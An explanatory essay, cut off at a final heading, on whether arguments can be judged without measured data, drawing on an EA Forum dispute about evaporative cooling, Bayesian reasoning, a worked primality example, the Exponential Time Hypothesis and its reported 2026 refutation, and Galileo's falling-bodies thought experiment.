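# Can arguments be judged without data?

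## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

People often argue about things nobody has measured, such as whether a new rule will backfire, why a club fell apart, or what some technology will do in twenty years. Some hold that such arguments should not be judged until somebody collects data. Others reply that people can tell good reasoning from bad by examining the reasoning itself, and that even armchair reasoning draws on a great deal of past experience. The disagreement occurs in logic, statistics, medicine and economics, and also in ordinary quarrels, where it is usually a complaint that a claim has "no evidence".

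One such dispute took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It was about an idea from *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, asked why cults sometimes become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that people who have given away their possessions cannot bear to admit a mistake, so they believe more strongly. Yudkowsky offered a different explanation, based on an analogy with physics. When the fastest atoms escape from a trap, they take more than the average amount of energy with them, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. Similarly, if a shock drives the doubters out of a group first, the remaining members will be more extreme on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. He gave three examples. A member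 of a 1950s flying-saucer cult walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. Many followers of the novelist Ayn Rand broke away when her affair with a colleague became known, while the most devoted stayed. A mailing list moved to the political left after its libertarians got tired of insults and quit.

In December 2022 a poster called freedomandutility applied this model (a simplified description of part of the world, from which one can derive consequences) to effective altruism, in *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now*. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had just collapsed. The post suggested that if the mildest supporters were leaving, those who stayed might be worse at spotting the movement's mistakes. One sceptical reader replied that the model's only empirical support was the three anecdotes, and that since almost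 all social science is wrong, its predictions were almost worthless. When another reader objected that this was itself a very strong assertion, the sceptic answered that the model had no good causal inference, no regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with another), no more than four data points, no in-depth case studies and no record of practitioners using it successfully. The sceptic added that macroeconomic models still predict poorly, even though they have thousands of data points and banks use them, and saw no reason to ask less of an analogy with cold atoms.

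The sceptic then worked the complaint up into a post of its own, *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* (2022), and the same opponent answered there. Every model simplifies, the answer went, and people vary far more than the things physics describes. A model is only as good as its assumptions, but an imperfect one can still be of use, especially where the data have large gaps. (The statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong, but some are useful, makes the same point.)

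### Arguments and their parts

In logic, an argument is a set of premises offered as support for a conclusion. In "The street is wet this morning, so it rained in the night," the wet street is the premise and the rain is the conclusion. A warrant is the general claim that justifies the step from premise to conclusion. The warrant here is that a wet street in the morning means rain in the night. Warrants are often left unstated, as this one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* treats such unstated links as implicit premises, which a critic has to identify and assess like the rest. In one of its examples, a defence lawyer said that a sentence did not fit the crime because it was unprecedented in length. The argument works only if sentences should never be of unprecedented length, which is much more doubtful than anything the lawyer said.

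An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The street argument is not valid as it stands, since a burst pipe would also wet the street. Adding the premise "whenever the street is wet in the morning, it rained in the night" makes it valid, but still not sound, because the new premise is false. This change moves the doubt from the step between premises and conclusion into a premise, where it is easier to see, but it makes rain no more believable. Some logicians recommend rewriting every argument this way because it exposes the doubt, while critics find the method too restrictive for everyday reasoning.

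A valid argument may still not be worth making. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) repeats this example: Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, therefore Marie Curie was a physicist. The conclusion follows from the premise, but nobody could learn anything from it. Many good arguments are also not valid, including every careful generalisation from a sample.

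Measured data are recorded observations made to answer the question at hand, such as a reading from a rain gauge set out the evening before. The person who looks out of the window at the wet street and infers rain has no such reading. They rely on years of experience with wet streets and rainy nights, which the warrant summarizes. Implicit evidence is past experience that supports a premise or a warrant without anyone citing it.

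A claim is a priori if one can justify it without relying on experience. "Either it rained in the night or it did not" is a priori. So is the claim that the original street argument is invalid, because one only has to conceive of another way for a street to get wet, such as a burst pipe. Whether a pipe did burst is not a priori, because someone has to check.

Judging an argument is different from judging its conclusion. An argument that it rained can be bad even if it did rain. Showing that an argument is bad removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but doesn't give a reason to believe the opposite.

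### What a reader can check without facts

Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, took shape in the 1970s around a textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. They required premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. "Acceptable" replaces "true" because everyday arguments often involve uncertain or ethical claims that nobody can simply look up. In the street argument, the premise that the street is wet is acceptable because one can check it by looking out of the window, and relevant because a wet street makes it more likely that it rained, but whether it is sufficient depends on where one lives.

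Hoffmann and Catrambone expand the three tests to eight criteria for identifying plainly bad arguments. After grading 475 student argument maps against six criteria, Hoffmann found that he needed two more. The pair wanted criteria on which educated assessors would agree, and continue to agree, but such criteria can still depend on facts. Their example of a premise anyone can reject is "all birds fly", which assessors know is false only because people have observed penguins. The table regroups the eight criteria by what can be judged from the wording alone.

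| Test | What the wording alone can show | What takes facts about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion clear? | "This car is too expensive, and it is cheap" contradicts itself | Little, beyond knowing what the terms mean |
| Are the premises clear? | "More difficult to cure" leaves out the comparison | Little, beyond context |
| Are the premises acceptable? | Only self-contradiction | Almost everything, penguins included |
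| Does some premise address each part of the conclusion? | "Public resources" appears in the conclusion and nowhere else | Sometimes how to count the parts, as with rules on prescriptions |
| Are the premises relevant? | A premise merely repeats the conclusion | Whether the conclusion would be less likely if the premise were false |
| Are they sufficient? | "He will be late, because he will *probably* go through downtown" claims too much certainty | How large or varied a sample is enough |
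| Has the arguer grouped the premises correctly? | A part of the conclusion depends on one particular premise | Whether plastered-down hair still suggests a swim if the swimming suit is dry |
| Do any of the statements contradict each other? | Most contradictions | Conflicts that only a specialist would notice |

Readers can use the middle column to show that an argument is bad but not that it is sound, because an argument can be lucid, consistent and properly hedged and still start from a false premise. Finding faults also takes more judgment than the table suggests. Hoffmann and Catrambone report good agreement between two coders, but under laboratory conditions and after a lot of training, and they concede a large grey area.

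The evaporative cooling argument combines arithmetic with a claim about who leaves a group. Suppose five members have fervour scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for an average of 6. If the member with a score of 2 leaves, the average of the rest is 7. This needs no anecdotes, and no survey could overturn it. The claim that doubters are the ones who leave does depend on data. A commenter called lastmistborn, replying to freedomandutility, denied it outright for effective altruism after FTX, saying that the people most likely to leave were those who cared most about transparency and evidence, committed believers whose own beliefs were driving them out. In that case the average might fall. Nobody in the thread had figures on who was leaving, though a survey could have supplied some.

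The flying-saucer story has since lost much of its value. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book by three psychologists who joined the cult under cover with paid observers. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) went through newly unsealed archives and found that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its members soon dropped the prophecy. Kelly also notes that later researchers who watched other groups whose predictions failed mostly saw conviction and recruitment decline. Someone may still have left the house that night, but there is no longer good reason to believe that those who stayed became more committed, which the story was meant to help explain. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, participants applied this point to Yudkowsky's essay, although one commenter, who had not read the original book, suspected Kelly of overselling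 the discrepancy. Neither the sceptic nor the opponent had questioned the story in 2022, and they could not have found the problem by examining the essay's logic, because finding it required archival research.

### Two senses of "evidence"

In the broad sense, evidence is anything that should change how probable a claim is. Hoffmann and Catrambone quote a test of relevance adapted from the US Federal Rules of Evidence, under which a premise is relevant if it has "any tendency to make its conclusion more or less probable". A wet street can pass this test, and so can an anecdote, even if it changes the probability only slightly.

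People who work in evidence-based medicine or evidence-based policy usually use "evidence" more narrowly, to mean tested findings, ideally from a randomised trial. Such a trial assigns people to treatments by chance so that other differences between the groups tend to even out. The sceptic uses this narrower sense when listing what evaporative cooling lacked.

One speaker may say "there is no evidence for that", meaning that nobody has run a trial, while the other hears "there is no reason to believe that". Both parties on the forum confused these two meanings. Three anecdotes are not evidence in the narrow sense, but that does not mean they should count for nothing. The opponent objected that the sceptic's claim about social science came without evidence. The sceptic did have evidence in the broad sense, the poor forecasting record of a well-funded field, but had no count of how many social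 science findings turn out wrong.

The broad sense has the advantage that one can do sums with it. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of an observation on a claim:

odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if the claim is false)

Suppose the wet street is in a dry town, where it rains one night in ten. Before anyone looks out of the window, the odds of rain are 1 to 9. This is the prior, the probability of a claim before the new data come in. Rain always leaves the street wet, but the council also washes it after one dry night in four, so a wet street is four times as likely after rain as after a dry night. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by four gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, about 31%. Counting nights gives the same answer. In forty nights, four are rainy and thirty-six are dry, and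 the council washes the street after nine of the dry ones, so four of the thirteen wet mornings follow rain.

The wet street triples the probability of rain, but rain is still less likely than not. So a person who says "that is evidence" and a person who says "that doesn't show it rained" can both be right. In a town with the same council and the same lorry, but where it rains every other night, the wet street would raise even odds of rain to 4 to 1, or 80%. The same argument goes from poor to fairly good because it rests on different experience of how often it rains.

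The sceptic can also use the rule to make a better objection than that there are only three cases. An author looking for illustrations can find three groups that hardened after losing their moderates whether or not groups usually do so. The stories are then nearly as likely if the model is false as if it is true, so the ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. Three such groups picked at random would have been much stronger evidence.

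### Three positions

The strictest position is that no argument should be judged without measured data. The best support for it is that plausible reasoning has so often been wrong. *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* lists examples that its author thinks are each more than 80% likely to be wrong. One is that raising interest rates must raise inflation because firms pass on their costs, as a handyman friend does when he charges £150 a day plus materials. Another is that giving cash to the poor must deepen poverty because poor households already spend a lot on alcohol and tobacco. A third is that a minimum wage must cost jobs, which was long the textbook view. Each comes with a mechanism and an observation, but someone could build an equally plausible case for the opposite in an hour. Commenters on the post objected, with some justice, that several of the examples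 would fool hardly anyone. The author doesn't hold the strictest position either. The post exempts fields where people get quick feedback on their models, and in the earlier thread the same writer admitted to using weaker social science when a decision has to be made. The post asks readers to be much more uncertain about intuitive arguments, which is itself a kind of verdict on them.

The opposing view is that every argument already rests on experience. People infer rain from a wet street because they have seen rain before, and the sceptic's low opinion of social models came from years of reading economics. On this view, a better question than whether an argument has evidence is how much experience supports it and how well that experience fits the new case. This seems right but incomplete, because experience can mislead. The handyman's prices are experience too, and someone who grew up in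 the rainy town will confidently misread wet streets in the dry one. People who hold this view also need to explain arithmetic, which does not seem to depend on experience.

A third camp holds that some qualities of an argument can be judged without data and others cannot. One commenter on the sceptic's post said that people should replace a transparently dumb argument with a better hypothesis and test a subtly dumb one. On this view, nobody needs a survey to refute a contradiction. But it leaves open where the line falls, and an economist who finds a claim obviously wrong may be relying on regressions read years ago and since forgotten. Still, the wording of an argument can sometimes show how badly it needs testing. Another commenter pointed out that a longer causal chain has more places to go wrong or to miss a parallel path with the opposite effect. If a chain has five steps, each 80%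 likely given the ones before, all five hold only about a third of the time.

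## A prime number and a refuted conjecture in mathematics

Arithmetic is the obvious subject on which to judge arguments without data, because finding out whether a number is prime doesn't require a survey. It served as a counterexample in a 2015 dispute on LessWrong. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, the organiser of a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays announced that they were quitting the site because its members drew firm conclusions, notably about the dangers of AI, from untested analogies and thought experiments. In the comments, the author conceded that thought experiments had served Einstein well, but only as a way of noticing confusion. The author held that an argument could expose a conflict between two beliefs, or show that somebody had not fully taken in data they already had, but that it was not evidence and nobody should change a belief because of it.

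One commenter answered by asking whether 3,339,799 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Someone with no idea might put the chance at 50%. But only 25 of the first 100 numbers are prime, and primes get rarer as numbers grow, so the chance for a number in the millions must be below 25% and is probably much lower. The commenter thought it perfectly proper to change one's mind because of this argument, without an experiment.

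### The odds on 3,339,799

The prime number theorem gives a much sharper estimate. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 3,339,799 is about 15.02, so about one in fifteen numbers of this size, or 6.7%, is prime.

The number ends in 9, so it is not divisible by 2 or 5. Its digits add up to 43, which is not a multiple of 3, so it is not divisible by 3. The share of whole numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or 4/15. Every large prime is among them, so the probability that the number is prime rises from 6.7% to 6.7% ÷ (4/15), or about 25%.

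After that one has to try larger factors. If the number is not prime, at least one of its prime factors is no larger than its square root, about 1,827, and there are 281 primes up to that point. Somebody who tries them in order will grow more confident with each failure that the number is prime. Among numbers of this size, about 55% of those with no prime factor below 100 are prime. The share rises to about 86% for those with no prime factor below 1,000, and to about 91% for those that none of the first 208 primes divides. But the 209th prime is 1,289, and 1,289 × 2,591 = 3,339,799, so the number is not prime.

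Belief went from 50% to 6.7%, then to 25%, and in the end to zero, and nobody looked at anything except digits. Every change was reasonable, including the long climb in the wrong direction. (The commenter may also have picked a number that looks prime to make the question harder, but that would be ordinary evidence about the commenter.)

One reply in the thread was that working out how primes are distributed is itself a kind of experiment, that mathematics is unique in this respect, and that questions about the real world need evidence from outside our heads. That is a larger concession than it seems, because people also calculate about the real world, as when an engineer works out from known figures whether a beam will hold. Another participant pointed out that people who make New Year's resolutions often already know enough to predict that they will break them, if they thought it through.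 The author replied that such examples all involved data that somebody had not fully absorbed, and had no objection to absorbing them. By then the two sides agreed that reasoning can show what known facts imply, and much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "evidence". In the broad sense, the fact that 3 does not divide the number is evidence, although it is not an observation of the world.

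### Probability for people who have not finished calculating

Standard probability theory does not allow for any of this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Given the rules of arithmetic, 3,339,799 could not have been prime, so a reasoner who obeyed the theory perfectly would have given "it is prime" a probability of 0 before trying any factors. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because "3 does not divide it" was also certain from the start, and learning something already certain doesn't change any other probability. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem with a bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the bettor has to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

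Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, proposed a remedy in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone who has not yet found the factor 1289 may treat the question of whether the number is prime as open, but must revise their probability once they find it. A person can then legitimately change a probability by calculation as well as by observation. However, the rules give much less guidance on which probability to hold in the meantime.

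The same puzzle arises in computer science. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* considers a network with exactly one largest clique, where a clique is a group of points that are all linked to each other, and the probability that the network's seventeenth point belongs to it. The network already determines the answer and nothing was drawn at random, so a probability seems to make no sense here. But finding the clique may take far more computing power than anyone has. The essay suggests that the state of a good algorithm partway through its run could represent what an observer with that much computing power knows.

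In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) went further and defined what makes probabilities for unfinished calculations good. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in "3,339,799 is prime" is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price works as a probability. Each day, a slow but reliable process publishes more proofs, and traders, which are computer programs with limited running time, buy and sell shares. The paper gives an algorithm that sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

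This condition pushes prices towards sensible values long before the proofs arrive. If the market kept pricing large numbers ending in 5 as though they might be prime, a trader who had noticed the pattern could get rich by selling those shares every day. For remote digits of pi in which no efficient program can find a pattern, the price of each possible digit settles near 10%. The guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't cover the price of any one number on any one day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Still, it shows that "change your beliefs when you calculate" can be a precise rule with a standard for following it well, which the 2015 post did not allow for.

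### Whether arithmetic rests on experience

Someone could accept all this and still say that the person relied on experience earlier, when learning to count and divide. Philosophers have argued about this for nearly three centuries.

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), distinguished relations of ideas from matters of fact. His example of a relation of ideas is that three times five is half of thirty. Thought alone can establish it, and denying it leads to a contradiction. The claim that the sun will rise tomorrow concerns a matter of fact. We can imagine the sun not rising without contradiction, and only experience gives us a reason to expect that it will. For Hume, the factors of 3,339,799 would be a relation of ideas, and the connection between the wet street and rain would be a matter of fact.

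John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that arithmetic is not so different from the rest of science. He thought that "two and one make three" was an extremely well-confirmed generalisation about things such as pebbles, since anyone can rearrange three pebbles into a pair and a single one. Gottlob Frege objected in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that, on this view, two and one would not make three if objects could not be moved apart. He also doubted that anyone had observed the facts supposedly behind very large numbers, and surely nobody has ever laid out 3,339,799 pebbles in 1,289 rows of 2,591. Mill could answer that people learn the rules from small collections and apply them to large ones.

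Mill has a harder time explaining how people treat exceptions. They accept that a penguin refutes "all birds fly", but they don't let a count of objects refute a multiplication. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer considered someone who counts what they took to be five pairs of objects and gets nine. That person concludes that they miscounted or that one of the objects has gone missing, not that twice five is sometimes nine.

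W. V. Quine explained this without dividing knowledge into two kinds. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When something unexpected happens, people can restore consistency by changing any of several beliefs, and they prefer the change that least disturbs the rest. Arithmetic is near the centre of the web, and giving it up would upset nearly every other belief, so people conclude that they miscounted. Quine thought that no belief was immune to revision in principle, and mentioned that some physicists had proposed revising a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

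One difficulty with this picture is that deciding whether an experience conflicts with the web takes logic. Laurence BonJour developed a related objection in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). Nearly every argument goes from things people have observed to something they have not, and the claim that the observations support the conclusion is not another observation. In the street example, a thousand rainy nights followed by wet mornings may support the warrant, but nobody observes that those nights are a guide to this one. BonJour argued that if nobody can justify such a step without experience, then nobody can justify reasoning beyond what they see, and to reject a priori knowledge is "intellectual suicide". He relied on rational insight, a capacity to see that something must be so, and admitted that it can go wrong. Critics ask how this capacity works and how anybody could check it, and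 he had no answer that satisfied them.

Timothy Williamson doubts that the distinction matters as much as both sides think. In *How Deep Is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* (2013), he describes a man who learns the words "crimson" and "red" separately, from samples, without being told how they are related. The man imagines something crimson, judges that it is red, and concludes that all crimson things are red. This looks a priori, because he does not cite any sample as evidence. But his experience taught him the two words and also trained the skill he uses to make the judgment. Williamson points out that the man could use much the same skills, together with memory, to judge that the recent volumes of a reference book are all red, which everyone would count as knowledge from experience.

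His description fits long division well. People can divide 3,339,799 by 1289 only because years of school exercises trained them to. But they do not generalise from those exercises to get the answer, and a thousand more exercises would not make it any more correct. So the claim that experience lies behind every argument is plausible as an account of how people became able to reason, but much less plausible as a claim that every argument rests on implicit evidence.

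### The regress of Achilles and the Tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as well as writing the *Alice* books, published a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. His example came from Euclid, but the prime number will serve. Suppose the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) A product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is not prime.
- (B) 3,339,799 is the product of 1289 and 2591.

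Achilles expects the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that 3,339,799 is not prime. The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet see why it should accept Z. Achilles therefore asks it to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still wants to know why it should accept Z, so Achilles needs another premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This goes on for ever, and the Tortoise never has to accept Z.

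The usual diagnosis is that Achilles went wrong when he agreed to write C down as a premise. Following a rule of inference is something a reasoner does, and adding premises cannot replace it. Even if the warrant of the wet-street argument is written out as a premise, somebody still has to draw the conclusion.

Carroll's regress is a serious problem for the strong claim that everything in an argument is evidence. If we could accept a step only after seeing evidence that it was a good one, we would need another step to connect that evidence to the argument, and then evidence for that step too. No argument could begin, including one from the results of a trial, because even someone who trusts only measured data has to infer a conclusion from it.

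Because of the regress, an arguer does not have to defend the step from premises to what follows from them, but still has to defend a warrant like the one about wet streets, which is a claim about the world and can be false. The regress also leaves open whether people learned their rules from experience. A child may have learned to reason from A and B to Z by example and correction, as Williamson's account would suggest.

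### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Mathematicians also hold beliefs that they cannot prove, and they rely more openly on past experience for these. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Imagine a host with a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cleo stays away", each naming at most three guests. The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions at once. With n possible guests there are 2^n guest lists. For 100 guests that is about 10^30, far too many to try.

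Cleverer methods are faster. The best known running time in August 2026 was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Each extra guest multiplies the work by 1.307 instead of 2, so 100 guests take roughly 400 billion steps, ignoring smaller factors. Researchers had lowered the 1.307 figure over the years, and one may ask whether they could keep lowering it to as close to 1 as they liked.

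The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999, is the conjecture that there is some constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on its hardest inputs, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version, SETH, is the conjecture that the best possible running time approaches 2^n as the number of variables allowed in each clause grows.

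Nobody had proved ETH, but many results assumed it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, mention hundreds if not thousands of results of the form "if ETH is true, this other problem is hard too". As late as October 2025, *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?*, a thesis on algorithms for conserving biological diversity, described ETH as widely believed, though it noted some doubts about SETH.

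The reasons for believing it were not proofs. Bill Gasarch set them out in a note that he left unpublished for two years, then posted in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. He began with the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time no greater than some fixed power of the input's size, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check that fast. Many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and its relatives, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He was more persuaded by the fact that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He had no comparable theorem for ETH, only the failed attempts and his own opinion that it was true.

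Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argued that too much scepticism can harm science, and that researchers would not reach the truth any faster by discarding all evidence short of proof. Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, gave probabilities for his beliefs in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, but warned that they were not rigorous and that the comparisons between them mattered more. As Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Williams gave P = NP a 20% probability. He gave 50% to TC0 = NC1, which equates two classes of simple circuits, and 80% to NEXP = coNEXP, an equality Fortnow found hard to fathom.

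Because ETH implies P ≠ NP, Williams could not consistently give ETH more than the 80% he gave P ≠ NP. Fortnow thought the 20% for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. He wrote that people who expected an upset were picking out the few past surprises, like someone who expects to win the lottery because others have won it. Besides, complexity theory had seen no surprise of that size since the early 1990s.

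On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, apart from smaller factors, as 2 to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √log n. The multiplier log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive constant c. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, which implies it. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. A day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reported that one of its own models had found such an algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

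### What the failed searches had been evidence for

A failed search is evidence that something doesn't exist only to the extent that the search would have found it. For 3,339,799, one can calculate this exactly. Dividing by a prime always shows whether it is a factor, there are only 281 primes to try, and mathematicians know how often numbers that survive that many tests are prime. The 91% estimate that it was prime was well founded, even though the number had a factor. For the conjecture, nobody had a comparable list of possible algorithms, so nobody could say whether decades of work had covered most of them or hardly any.

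The failures were also less independent than their number might suggest. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) discusses a related conjecture about the best running time for versions of the problem with longer conditions, which people had proposed because all the known approaches ran into the same limit. If a hundred researchers use three approaches, their failures are strong evidence about those approaches but weak evidence about a fourth, much as trying to divide a number by 7 a hundred times doesn't show whether it is divisible by 1289.

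Gasarch's distinction between P ≠ NP and ETH matters here too. An algorithm for 3-SAT fast enough to prove P = NP would also give a fast algorithm for the travelling salesman's problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. So every failure to find a fast algorithm for tours is also a failure to find one for 3-SAT. Combining failures on different problems in this way works much less well for ETH. Fortnow notes that translating the tour problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables for the new algorithm to be useful. People could therefore have kept failing at the tour problem without learning whether ETH was true.

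Practical experience with 3-SAT did not help in judging ETH. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time simply tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), which no computer could store. The running-time formula helps explain why. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant left out, the multiplier of n in the exponent, log log n / √log n, is still 1/2 when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The old record of 1.307^n has a multiplier of about 0.39, so it would still be faster. Slow solvers on real inputs were just as likely if ETH was false as if it was true, so by Bayes' rule they should not have changed the odds.

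The searches did support a more modest claim, that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm of a kind researchers knew how to look for. A fast algorithm could still be simple enough for people to understand, though the searches may seem to suggest otherwise. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Fortnow's observation that big surprises had stopped was a fair reading of the record in 2018, but that record consisted of what human researchers had found, so it was a poor guide to what would happen once AI was also searching.

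Theorems about the conjecture did not settle the matter either. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018) proved that any refutation of SETH would also give faster algorithms for certain circuits. The paper remarked that a believer would take this as confirmation that SETH was true, and a sceptic as advice on where to start refuting it. Both could accept the proof and still draw opposite lessons because they began with different priors.

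Much of the work that assumed ETH can survive with a slightly weaker premise. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990, nine years before ETH. In one equivalent form, it rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithm is not nearly that fast. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the hardness results that assumed ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The original arguments were valid, and ETH's failure made them unsound, but as Fortnow points out, it did not make their conclusions false.

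When people have long failed to find a method, they have sometimes been right to conclude that none exists. As Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), people "knew" that no ruler-and-compass method could divide every angle into three equal parts long before Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837, although they had no idea what a proof would look like. Of four of his own favourite unproved assumptions about the hardness of problems, Gasarch counted one that had turned out true and three, including ETH, that had just turned out false. Four favourites are not a random sample of conjectures, but these results are a reason to be less confident in the next one. He now suggests replacing ETH with something weaker. P ≠ NP, for which he always thought the case was better, remains unproved. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that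 Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle that question soon.

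## Galileo's argument that heavy and light bodies fall together

The sceptic in the 2015 dispute about primes accepted that reasoning can expose a conflict between two beliefs. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is a famous attempt to do this, and some philosophers think it also establishes a physical law without any new observation. It appears in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle and Sagredo is an intelligent layman. Fowler reproduces the passage in English in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*.

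Aristotle, as Galileo presents him, held that bodies fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Sagredo objects that he has tried it. When he dropped a cannon ball and a half-pound musket ball from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres), the cannon ball landed less than a span ahead. Salviati then offers to prove the point "even without further experiment". His argument, with his own figures for the speeds, goes like this:

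1. Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones. (This is Aristotle's view, assumed for the sake of argument.)
2. A large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small stone at a speed of four.
3. If someone ties a slower body to a faster one, the slower body holds the faster one back and the faster one hurries the slower one along.
4. So the tied pair falls at less than eight.
5. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone.
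6. So the pair falls at more than eight.

Steps 4 and 6 cannot both be true, so at least one of the assumptions has to go, and Galileo drops the first. (Falling bodies actually accelerate, so a modern reader can take eight and four as accelerations.)

### What the argument takes for granted

Simplicio accepts step 3 at once. Galileo had supported that step with examples in an earlier version of the argument, in the manuscript *De Motu* (about 1590). *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf, 2018) quotes one in which a piece of wood and an inflated bladder, tied together, fall more slowly than the wood alone and faster than the bladder alone. Anyone who finds this obvious has probably seen things drag on each other. By 1638 Galileo had replaced the examples with the principle that every falling body has a natural speed which only force or resistance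 can change.

An Aristotelian could still reject step 3. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, asks whether the tied stones are one body or two, and either answer removes the contradiction. If they are one body, that body has its own natural speed, above eight, and contains no slower body to hold it back. If they are two, the small one does slow the large one, but there is no single heavier body that ought to fall faster.

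This escape has a strange consequence, which Schrenk illustrates with an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The rod connecting the two ends of a falling dumbbell gets thinner and thinner until it snaps. If speed is proportional to weight, and the ends would fall at eight and four on their own, the dumbbell falls at twelve until the rod snaps, however thin it gets. The ends must then suddenly slow to eight and four. Hardly anyone can believe this. Schrenk answers that people find it incredible because of what they know about how things move, not because it involves a logical contradiction. That seems right, and it means that the refutation of Aristotle already relies on some implicit evidence, though very little, and of a kind that everybody has.

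Step 6 also assumes that only the pair's weight affects its speed, an assumption Galileo does not list. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, gives a case where this is false. If a parachute made of thin gold leaf is tied to a gold nugget, the pair is heavier than the nugget alone but falls more slowly. This is not a contradiction, because the pair has a different shape from a nugget of the same total weight.

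Together, both assumptions imply much more than a contradiction. Galileo's later notes use two identical bricks, as Giovanni Battista Benedetti had done in 1553. Dropped side by side, the bricks fall at the same speed. If someone glues them together, the double brick must fall at a speed between theirs, which is that same speed. This holds for any number of bricks. If weight alone determines speed, then any two bodies whose weights are whole multiples of some small unit must also fall alike, whatever they are made of. The conclusion that all bodies fall alike therefore depends on assuming that material, density and shape make no difference, which is most of what needed proving.

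In the dialogue, Galileo concludes only that large and small bodies fall at the same speed "provided they are of the same specific gravity", meaning the same density. Palmieri (2005), in *Spuntar lo scoglio più duro*, points out that modern discussions often leave this condition out. It matters because Galileo used the same argument in 1590 while rejecting the law it supposedly proves, that all bodies fall at the same speed. He believed then that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their densities. That belief is consistent with the argument, because gold and wood tied together have a combined density between the two, so the density law also predicts an intermediate speed.

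### The same reasoning about electric charge

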